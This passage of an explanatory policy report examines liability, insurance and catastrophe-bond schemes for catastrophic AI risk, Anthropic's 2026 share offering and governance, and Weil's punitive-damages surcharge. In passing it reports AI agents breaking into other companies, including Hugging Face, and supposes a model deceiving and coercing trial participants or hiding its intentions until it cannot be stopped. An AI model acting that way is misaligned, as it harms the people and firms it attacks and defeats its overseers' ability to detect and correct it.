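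The formula adds up the chances that damage will reach each dollar between C and M. Nobody has observed an American accident in that range, so Dubin and Rothwell started with the premiums that operators paid for their first $160 million of cover and the commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve through these points to estimate the other probabilities. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988.

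In a comment on the paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reported that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the terms of the insurance contracts. They concluded that the subsidy was between a tenth and a quarter of the earlier estimate. For the period after 1988, that would be $2.2 million to $5.5 million.

A small change in the curve can produce differences just as large. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that damage exceeds $160 million, the cap is $10 billion and the worst possible accident costs $100 billion. If an accident ten times as large is ten times as rare, the expected damage above the cap is about $37,000 per reactor per year. If it is only about three times as rare, the expected damage is about $550,000, or fifteen times as much. Premiums for the first $160 million provide very little evidence about which curve is right.

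Heyes later criticized the method behind both papers, including his own, in Regulation. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true chance of a disaster and has priced the policy accordingly. Heyes thought nobody knew it and called the problem "symmetric ignorance". He guessed that the subsidy could be from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so that range equals $40 million to $2.4 billion per reactor, more than either paper found for the years after 1988. His article also converts his own corrected estimate, a few million dollars per reactor, into 2 to 3 cents, which is far too high. The figures in cents are probably a mistake, but his objection to the method still holds.

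Some supporters of nuclear power deny that the act subsidizes the industry. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes a later article by Rothwell, who concluded that the industry had received no direct subsidy through the act. Heyes answers this kind of argument by saying that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, the offer would help him whether or not he crashed.

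The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Critics compare the act with a rule under which operators insure against all the damage they might cause. Rothwell compares it with ordinary liability, under which a company pays for damage until it is bankrupt. An example is an operator with one reactor, $5 billion of assets and $500 million of insurance that causes a $50 billion accident.

| | Ordinary liability | Price-Anderson |
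|---|---|---|
| Victims receive | $5.5bn | $16.3bn |
| The operator pays from its own money | $5bn | $0.17bn |
| Victims' loss if Congress does nothing | $44.5bn | $33.7bn |

Under the act, victims get about three times as much and the company that caused the accident pays about a thirtieth as much, so the act can be better for victims and still be a weaker deterrent.

Fines can make up for some of the lost deterrence. The act also covers contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy, and in their case the government ultimately pays all the damages, up to $16.6 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department can fine contractors for safety violations, and employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal penalties. The department can impose a fine before any accident happens, but only if someone detects the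 violation.

### Copying the design for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. Five proposals borrow parts of the nuclear system or try to fill the same gap in private insurance.

| Proposal | Who pays for a catastrophe | Who gains a reason to monitor |
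|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer's insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer |
| A mutual insurer | All its member developers | The mutual and its members |
| Shared residual liability | The developer until its money runs out, then its competitors | The competitors |
| A federal backstop | Insurers, then the industry, then taxpayers | Insurers, developers and the government |
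| Catastrophe bonds | The investors who bought the bonds | The investors |

### Compulsory insurance

In 2024 Trout proposed strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As with reactors, only one party, the developer, would be liable, its liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance. He wants the cap set well above what developers could pay themselves. But he doubts that raising it much beyond $200 billion would make them more careful, and expects they would scale back their activity instead.

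Kalinich's upper estimate of what private insurers could absorb at one company is $500 million, a four-hundredth of Trout's $200 billion. The nuclear market suggests that experience alone won't close this gap. At the time of Three Mile Island, private insurers offered $140 million of liability cover, roughly $600 million in today's money. They now offer $500 million, so after more than 45 years of data their cover has shrunk slightly in real terms.

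Making one company liable for everything also suits reactors better than AI. A reactor's operator controls the whole plant, whereas a developer's customers decide which tools and passwords to give an AI agent. If only the developer pays, customers have less reason to choose carefully. Trout cites research suggesting that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That argument is convincing when a model escapes during the developer's own tests, but much less so when a customer switches off a safeguard.

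Weil, who opposed the Illinois exemption, would also make insurance compulsory. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), he prefers insurers to auditors whom developers choose and pay, because insurers have their own money at stake. To keep up with the technology, policies would last a year and cover the whole company rather than a particular model. The insurer would reassess a developer that started a new frontier training run, released a model's weights or built a model with capabilities beyond those already tested.

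Weil points out that Price-Anderson's insurers priced coverage for reactors before any had melted down, so a lack of accidents needn't prevent a market from forming. He accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer that can't pay for a catastrophe is judgment-proof too. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also expects precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security, to reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is plausible for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but less so for safeguards against biological weapons, which may prevent no ordinary insurance claims.

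### A mutual with five members

Trout and colleagues also want frontier developers to jointly own a catastrophe insurer modeled on NEIL. They don't expect ordinary insurers to supply most of the money.

When a pool has few members, each has more reason to watch the others. If five equal developers shared the $9.5 billion that 95 reactors share in the earlier example, each would pay $1.9 billion, compared with $100 million per reactor. The improvement that saved $50,000 per reactor would save each developer $950,000 a year, which would nearly cover a $1 million inspection of a competitor.

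But a mutual with five members would spread losses badly if their models shared weaknesses, because members could face claims in the same year they had to help pay each other's. Developers also compete for the same customers and guard their methods, while many reactor operators sell power in different regions. The mutual would need its own inspectors, who could report safety problems to other members without revealing how a model works.

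The biggest difference from nuclear power is that nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. NEIL can insist on INPO membership because an operator without insurance risks losing its licence. An AI mutual that expelled a careless developer would lose a fifth of its funding, and the developer could keep operating without cover. The mutual would need legal backing to have power similar to NEIL's.

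### Paying what a competitor cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes another way to give developers a stake in one another's safety, which is to make them cover damages that a competitor can't pay. If a developer with $30 billion caused $100 billion of harm, it would pay all $30 billion, and its competitors would owe the remaining $70 billion. Four equally risky competitors would owe $17.5 billion each.

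Friedman's proposal is better than the nuclear design in one respect. A reactor operator that causes an accident pays no more per reactor than any other operator, but an AI developer that causes harm would pay until its money ran out, so it would have as much reason to be careful as it does under ordinary liability. Its competitors would also have a reason to monitor it. Friedman expects them to agree on safety standards and outside audits, and would add an exemption from competition law if necessary.

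He recognises that bankrupting a developer could be harmful if the developer was about to make a safety breakthrough, or if a less careful company would buy what was left. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum above which competitors pay. The responsible developer could repay their contributions over time as a loan, which would preserve some of its incentive.

Dividing the bill would be difficult. Friedman suggests basing each developer's share on its riskiness, with a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure but reflect only a developer's size, so a company with excellent monitoring would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. Friedman's proposal follows the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges banks by formula, but bank failures, unlike AI disasters, are common enough to test such a formula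 against.

The plan also lacks a yearly limit like the one that protects reactor operators. A bill of $17.5 billion could bankrupt a competitor that had done nothing wrong, particularly if the disaster had also frightened away its customers and investors. Spreading the payments over many years would reduce that danger, but victims would wait longer for their money.

### A federal layer

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop but introduce it in stages. Developers and insurers would pay first, then the industry as a whole, and only then the government. The first stage would be the incident database, because the government can't sensibly set the size of the layers without data on losses. This approach is more cautious than the one Congress took in 1957, when it capped nuclear liability with almost no commercial record. The risk of waiting is that a catastrophe could happen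 before the backstop exists.

CSIS also wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and who decides. It cites the pharmaceutical company Merck, whose insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion after a 2017 cyberattack because they considered it an act of war. The dispute lasted until 2024. An AI catastrophe could be even harder to classify if several models and a human attacker played a part.

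The proposal follows Price-Anderson less closely than CSIS suggests. CSIS describes a federal government that pays once the industry's money runs out, but Price-Anderson only requires Congress to consider whether to help when losses exceed the cap. Trout and colleagues give $500 million and $13 billion as the sizes of the nuclear layers and call the proportions in their AI diagram illustrative, but CSIS credits them with sketching an AI scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Neither report gives a worked-out figure for how much AI developers should pay before taxpayers do.

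As Heyes's car insurance example shows, a promise to pay is valuable to a developer even in years without a disaster, and it may make the developer less careful. CSIS is therefore wrong to argue that the backstop would cost nothing if AI turns out to be insurable and the government never has to pay. Trout and colleagues would have the government attach conditions, such as requiring developers to meet security standards or contribute to the cost. The government could also give insurers summary results, which no private inspector could produce, from its classified tests of whether models help people build weapons.

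### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

A catastrophe bond raises money before a disaster happens. Investors put cash into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a disaster meets the bond's definition, some or all of the cash goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

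AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for frontier developers, with a surcharge that depends on a safety index. Safer developers would pay less. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is so uncertain:

Yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money held

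If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would hold between about $350 million and $500 million, at most 5 per cent of the damage from a $10 billion disaster. Nuclear insurers charge about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22 per cent, for $500 million of cover. AI cover would therefore cost at least 45 times as much per dollar of cover, though much of the difference would pay for uncertainty and for setting the cash aside.

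The great advantage of the bonds is that investors hand over the cash before any disaster, so compensation doesn't depend on whether the developer, its competitors or an insurer can still pay afterwards. Investors might worry that AI shares would fall at the same time, but that wouldn't reduce the money already set aside.

The payout also depends on how the contract defines a disaster. Basing payment on a court judgment is accurate but slow. Basing it on a measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, is faster, but the disaster that happens may not meet the definition. If the bonds pay out when losses across the industry pass a set level, nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless developer shares the consequences with careful ones.

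Bondholders would have a reason to study a developer's safety, but unlike INPO they couldn't send in engineers or get a chief executive dismissed. Trout and colleagues add that investors know far less than developers do, so somebody would still have to set standards and carry out audits. The safety index would provide much of this, but the existing AI Safety Index shows how hard it is to grade practices from what companies publish.

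Even a perfect index would have little influence at this scale. If each developer's share of the bonds were $100 million, moving from the worst price to the best would save it $4 million a year. A developer that spends billions on training would be very unlikely to delay a model for that saving.

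## Anthropic's share offering: who absorbs the losses and who decides

Shareholders have put far more money into AI developers than insurers or catastrophe bonds are likely to supply. In November 2026 investors put about $118 billion into Anthropic, more than 200 times the losses that Kalinich thinks private insurers could absorb at one company. That money can pay victims only if Anthropic still has it when they make their claims, and investors who want it spent on safety can't outvote the seven founders.

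### The offering in figures

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). It sold 956 million shares, and its founders sold another 24 million. Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy 147 million more from the company. *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026), from NDTV Profit, puts the public sale at $93.5 billion and a private sale to technology and chip companies, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, at $26 billion. About $2 billion of the total went to the founders.

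The price then moved a great deal. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives the first-day figures below, and CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* gives those for the low and for December.

| Time | Share price | Value of all shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.10tn |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $1.47tn |
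| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.28tn |
| Low, within days of listing | about $73 | $0.96tn |
| Early December | about $123 | $1.62tn |

The last column uses the figure of 13.2 billion shares outstanding from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation in many headlines, also at the offer price, is higher because it also includes employees' options and shares reserved for future grants.

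Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In late November NDTV Profit, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported about $96 billion in cash, apparently before the new money. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, more than $70 billion falls due within 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in commitments without fixed dollar amounts.

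### What a shareholder can lose

If Anthropic paid $13.2 billion in damages, each share would lose about a dollar of value, all else being equal. An investor who had bought 100 shares for $8,300 would lose about $100. If the damages were $5 trillion, the company would fail and she would lose the whole $8,300, but because of limited liability she would not owe any of the remaining damages.

A shareholder's loss also doesn't show how much victims receive. If customers left after the accident, the share price might fall by $20 instead of $1. Shareholders would then lose $264 billion, while victims would still receive $13.2 billion. The extra loss gives the company another reason to be careful.

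Without limited liability, few people would invest, because someone with 100 shares might have to sell her house after a disaster she had no power to prevent. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, writing in Common Dreams before the offering, called limited liability a privilege that the state grants on the premise that someone insures, regulates or otherwise compensates for the harm a company does. Because no fund could compensate for an existential catastrophe, he wanted Congress to license frontier developers before they could sell shares to the public.

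Sachs makes a stronger case for a licence than for delaying Anthropic's share offering. He is right that the usual conditions for limited liability are largely missing, given how little insurance developers can buy. But delaying the offering would not have removed limited liability, because Anthropic's private investors already had it. Delaying it would also have left the company with less cash to pay victims.

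### Why market value is not money for victims

A company's market value is mostly an estimate of its future profits. At the offer price, Anthropic's shares were worth $1.1 trillion, while its cash, including the new money, came to perhaps $214 billion, about a fifth of the shares' value. A disaster could destroy the expected profits on the same day it created the victims' claims. The fall in the share price from $97 to $73 erased about $320 billion of market value without any disaster.

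The US Bankruptcy Code then determines who gets what remains. Lenders with collateral have first claim on that collateral. Bankruptcy costs, some wages and most taxes come next. Accident victims are usually ordinary unsecured creditors, who share what is left with suppliers and unsecured bondholders in proportion to their claims. Punitive damages rank lower in a liquidation. Shareholders come last, and suing the company for misleading them about its shares doesn't let them rank with the victims.

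A hypothetical developer's shares were worth $1.1 trillion before a disaster that did $300 billion of harm. The figures are invented, though the developer's cash is close to Anthropic's.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash | $200bn |
| Other assets, at resale value | $20bn |
| Taken by secured lenders | $15bn |
| Bankruptcy costs, wages and taxes | $5bn |
| Left for unsecured creditors | $200bn |
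| Victims' claims | $300bn |
| Suppliers' claims for broken contracts | $200bn |
| Paid on each dollar claimed | 40 cents |
| Victims receive | $120bn |
| Shareholders receive | 0 |

The victims recover $120 billion, about 11 per cent of the earlier market value, and are left with $180 billion in uncompensated losses. Without the suppliers' claims, they would have received $200 billion. A supplier normally has to try to resell the computing capacity and can claim only the loss that remains. But the capacity, like Broadcom's racks, would be hard to resell if the disaster had also frightened customers away from AI. If the suppliers' claims came to $500 billion, the victims would receive $75 billion.

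The developer could try to sell new shares to pay everyone. Investors would probably refuse, because the first $300 billion they put in would go to existing creditors. Anthropic has also issued 847 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, to a subsidiary devoted to public benefit, but those shares would be worthless to victims if the company failed.

### Who controls safety decisions

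Anthropic's shares separate ownership from control. The table combines two accounts of the prospectus, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
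| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | Limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters | Yes |

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so four of them can settle any ordinary shareholder question. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that holders of Class A shares can't change the result "regardless of how they vote".

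Each founder kept about 239 million shares, including options, so the seven together bear roughly an eighth of shareholders' losses. According to Mint, a founder can sell or give away 98 per cent of the shares held at the offering before losing a say over Class F. Four founders could then outvote everyone else with about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's shares between them. They would have little money at stake, whether from a disaster or from rushing a model to market. The founders have made a non-binding pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares.

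The trust has more direct power over safety. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the directors they choose make up most of the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, but it could replace directors who refused to delay a dangerous model, and the new board could dismiss him. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks better suited to general governance than to AI safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

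As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. This duty protects directors who choose caution. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, quotes the company's warning that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

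It does much less for people who want to force the directors to be cautious. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million worth is about 24,100 shares. A victim without shares can sue for her injuries but can't sue the directors for giving the public's interest too little weight. Even a shareholder who qualifies would probably lose if the directors had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person might approve.

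### Can investors demand more care?

Investors who can't win a vote can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. If this lowers the share price, Anthropic will find it more expensive to raise capital, and employees who hold its shares will lose wealth. This pressure has little effect just after the company has raised $118 billion, but it has more if the company needs more money to meet its commitments.

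Many future shareholders won't make that choice. Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq-100, a share index, on December 21. Investment products with more than $800 billion in assets track the index, and they buy the shares whatever their managers think of the company's safety tests.

The savers behind these funds might not oppose every slowdown in AI, although Sachs expects them to because a slowdown would hurt their pensions. Suppose a saver has $100,000 in an index fund, including $2,000 in Anthropic. A disaster that wiped out Anthropic and lowered every other company's value by 5 per cent would cost her $2,000 on Anthropic and $4,900 on the rest. She therefore has more reason to want AI developed carefully than someone who owns only Anthropic shares, who would ignore the damage to other companies. But a fund manager usually votes on her behalf, and the manager can't outvote Anthropic's founders.

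Sachs also wants executives and directors, who do make the decisions, to be personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings. Neither insurance nor company money could protect them. Like the threat of losing directors' insurance, this could make them heed warnings or discourage them from asking for any, so the law would have to define due care to include asking for warnings.

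### Do share prices reward safety?

Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and the first was that its models had behaved in harmful ways that nobody directed. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Orders still reached about six times the offering, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Freedom Bunker. Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares.

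High demand for the shares is weak evidence that investors don't care about safety. Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction of their order. The main risks had been public for years, so the price may already have reflected them. Nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company with safer models.

The worst risks may not affect the share price at all. As thezvi jokes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors who fear extinction have little financial reason to sell, because they couldn't use the cash if it happened.

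To find out whether an accident lowers a company's value, economists use an event study, which compares the share's movement on the day of the news with what the market's movement would predict:

Abnormal return = R − (a + b · M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. Economists estimate a, the share's usual drift, and b, its usual sensitivity to the market, from earlier trading, often over 100 days or more. Suppose a listed developer discloses a break-in by its agents and its shares fall 3 per cent while the market falls 1 per cent. If a is zero and b is 1.5, the market accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the fall and the other 1.5 are abnormal. But if abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, one of at least 1.5 per cent in either direction occurs on about 45 per cent of ordinary days.

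Two disclosures in 2026 are natural candidates for an event study, though no study of either seems to have appeared yet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates Meta's disclosure that its model had hacked another company to August 5, and Google's disclosure of three break-ins to September 18. Google's break-ins happened in May, so a study would measure the reaction to the disclosure and miss any earlier trading by people who already knew. Both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, which would dilute any effect on the share price. Some investors may even have bought the shares because they saw the break-ins as evidence of a capable model.

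Anthropic's own shares are no easier to interpret. On November 30, the day Amodei announced that he was delaying the next model, they rose 7.6 per cent, from $91.88 to $98.85, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. About two thirds of that gain came before the market opened. AI shares in general were recovering, and investors expected index funds to buy Anthropic. The shares had traded for only six days before that, too few to estimate a and b.

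A small effect of safety on the share price would be hard to separate from the effect of news about growth, even with years of data. Suppose a delay cuts one year's chance of a disaster that wipes out shareholders from 2 to 1.5 per cent. That adds about 0.5 per cent to the value of the shares, or $5.5 billion for a company worth $1.1 trillion. If analysts raise their forecasts of all future profits by 5 per cent on the same day, the shares gain $55 billion. With unexplained daily movements of 2 per cent, researchers would need about 125 similar events to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the safety effect.

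OpenAI's experience suggests that an accident can affect access to capital without moving any share price. WGCU reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, probably until 2027, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He made the decision himself, so it doesn't show that investors would have refused to buy.

### Money to wait, and bills that don't

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not rush to train or release its models, and would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He said Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure and that the new money strengthened its resolve. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk.

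Eleven days after the listing, Amodei (2026) claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The essay also announced a delay in training the company's next frontier model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety projects.

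This is better evidence than the pledge, because the company gave up something. It also counts against thezvi's October reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But a six-week delay in training is one of the cheaper ways to be careful, because existing models stay on sale and engineers can use the idle training chips for other work. If Anthropic had to withdraw its models from sale for six weeks instead, it would lose about $8 billion of revenue at its third-quarter rate and still owe most of its computing bills, which also come to about $8 billion over that period.

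Sachs and other critics worry about Anthropic's cloud computing bills. The company has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Each month of waiting therefore uses up money it can't recover, and public shareholders will see the effect in its quarterly results.

Amodei's argument is more convincing for the next year or so. With perhaps $214 billion in cash, Anthropic could pay the coming year's computing commitments three times over. After that, about $380 billion falls due by 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year, while revenue at the third-quarter rate is only $68 billion a year. Unless it raises more capital, Anthropic will need much higher sales just to pay for computing, and a long pause would become harder to afford each year.

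The pledge doesn't bind the company to accept that cost. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. In The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic has sometimes accepted short-term costs to do the right thing and sometimes hasn't.

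Sachs suggests making waiting cheaper by letting regulators order a pause that no computing contract can override. He also asks whether Anthropic's existing contracts would allow a pause without penalty. A clause that suspended payments during such a pause would shift part of its cost to Google, Amazon and the other suppliers. They would charge for that risk, as an insurer would, and would have a reason to ask, before signing, how likely a pause was.

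## Losses that nobody could repay

A bankrupt developer can still pay its victims something if it has assets left, the courts are working and the victims are alive. In the worst disasters AI researchers worry about, at least one of these conditions would fail. Insurance and damages would then do little or nothing for the victims, and could help only by making the developer more careful beforehand. Gabriel Weil and Cristian Trout have each designed a way to charge developers for such dangers before a catastrophe happens. Jeffrey Sachs thinks only a regulator with the power to stop a company can deal with these dangers.

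### Where repayment stops

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil calls harms that nobody could repay "practically non-compensable". Some would be too expensive to repay. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, so a disaster that killed a million people would do about $10 trillion of harm. Other disasters would disrupt society so badly that courts couldn't order payment and insurers couldn't make it, and human extinction would leave nobody to pay.

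Suppose a developer has $200 billion available for victims.

| Disaster | Harm | Victims receive | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than the developer's funds | $300bn | $200bn | 67% |
| Larger than almost anyone's funds | $10tn | $200bn | 2% |
| Courts and insurers stop working | Over $10tn | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody survives | No agreed price | 0 | 0 |

When almost none of the loss can be repaid, the expected uncompensated loss, p(L − R), is close to the whole expected harm, pL. The only way to reduce it then is to make the disaster less likely or less severe.

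The developer cannot pay more than $200 billion in damages, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $300 billion one.

Strict liability doesn't remove this limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability because a single failure could do more damage than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", but the developer probably couldn't absorb it either. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes that courts apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they already do to dynamite blasting. Strict liability would help victims like Hugging Face, whose losses OpenAI could probably afford to repay, much more than victims of a $10 trillion disaster.

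### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil supports strict liability but would add punitive damages on top of compensation for the plaintiff's harm. When a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for that risk too.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million. The same release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller harm that a court could try. For the developer to expect to pay $100 million, the surcharge on the smaller harm must be:

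$100 million ÷ 1/100 = $10 billion

The developer would then have a reason to reduce the larger danger. If it could halve the chance of the disaster for $30 million, it would do so, because its expected surcharge would fall by $50 million.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share of the surcharge:

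S = N · (CP / CT) · (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could repay, here $100 million. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer should have expected to owe. If the smaller harm costs $50 million, CT is 1 per cent of that, or $500,000. For a plaintiff who suffered the entire smaller harm, CP would be $50 million, which is 100 times CT, so the surcharge would be 100 times N, or $10 billion.

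The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of these values across all the smaller harms. If there is only one kind of smaller harm, EP and EA are equal and cancel out.

The formula also makes it harder for a developer to escape the surcharge by suppressing small failures. If the developer halved the chance of the smaller harm but left the disaster just as likely, CT would halve and the surcharge would double to $20 billion, so the developer would still expect to pay $100 million.

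However, Weil defines CT as expected harm but later describes it as the harm the model actually did. On the second reading, the surcharge would be only $100 million, and the developer would expect to pay $1 million for a $100 million risk.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) contains an example with the same problem. An AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so Weil awards each plaintiff $20 million in punitive damages. That is the right amount only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. If it had a one in ten chance of happening, each plaintiff should get $200 million.

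Weil suggests that evaluators estimate N by testing whether a model could cause a particular kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so if it could. A 1 in 100 chance that it could, times a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would, gives the 1 in 100,000 used above. Evaluators would add up the expected harm from each kind of catastrophe, though the total would be too low if they missed any. The jury would have to use the risk that a reasonable developer should have seen before release. The smaller harm would help evaluators decide what to test, but wouldn't justify raising the estimate afterwards.

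American law would have to change a great deal. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the actual harm. A $10 billion surcharge on a $50 million injury would be 200 times the harm. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on injuries that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

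### When the surcharge fails

The surcharge depends on developers expecting a smaller harm to come first. If a model would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, the expected surcharge might be close to zero however dangerous the model was. Weil concedes this, though he sees no strong reason to think that smaller harms will rarely come first. The Hugging Face breach supports his view for current agents, but it is much weaker evidence about more capable models, which may be better at avoiding detection.

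Weil favours compulsory insurance, which would help if the developer were overconfident, because a more cautious insurer would have to approve the risk. But if the insurer didn't expect any smaller harm, it wouldn't expect a claim either, and would have little reason to charge more.

The surcharge can also exceed what the developer can pay. In the next table, the danger is always a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, so the developer's expected payment should be $100 million.

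| Chance of the smaller harm | Surcharge needed | Expected payment if the company has $2bn | Expected payment if it has $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1bn | $100m | $100m |
| 1 in 100 | $10bn | $20m | $100m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100bn | $2m | $100m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1tn | $0.2m | $20m |

A rich developer does better, unless its model is much more dangerous. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $10 trillion disaster and a 1 in 100 chance of the smaller harm, the surcharge would have to be $1 trillion. A company with $200 billion would expect to pay only a fifth of what it should. For extinction, the surcharge would be even larger. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people come to $80,000 trillion, so even a one-in-a-million risk is an expected loss of $80 billion. The surcharge would then be $8 trillion, without counting future generations.

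It is also unclear how large a loss must be before it becomes uninsurable. Weil told AXRP that he understood policies to reach about $10 billion, although his paper assumed $1 trillion. Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb at most $500 million at one company. Weil would start with a low threshold and let developers show that they could buy more cover.

Experts will also disagree about the probabilities. If one puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, the surcharge is $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Public estimates would give a jury little help in choosing between them. According to Sachs, Amodei has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent, but the jury would need the risk from one company's decision to train or release one model.

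Weil says that juries don't have to be accurate as long as their errors average out, because developers' incentives depend on how much they expect to pay. But a company can't pay more than it has, which lowers the average. Suppose the right surcharge is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. A company with $12 billion in assets would pay either $1 billion or $12 billion, an average of $6.5 billion, so it would take too little care even though the juries were right on average.

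### A government insurer with fees in advance

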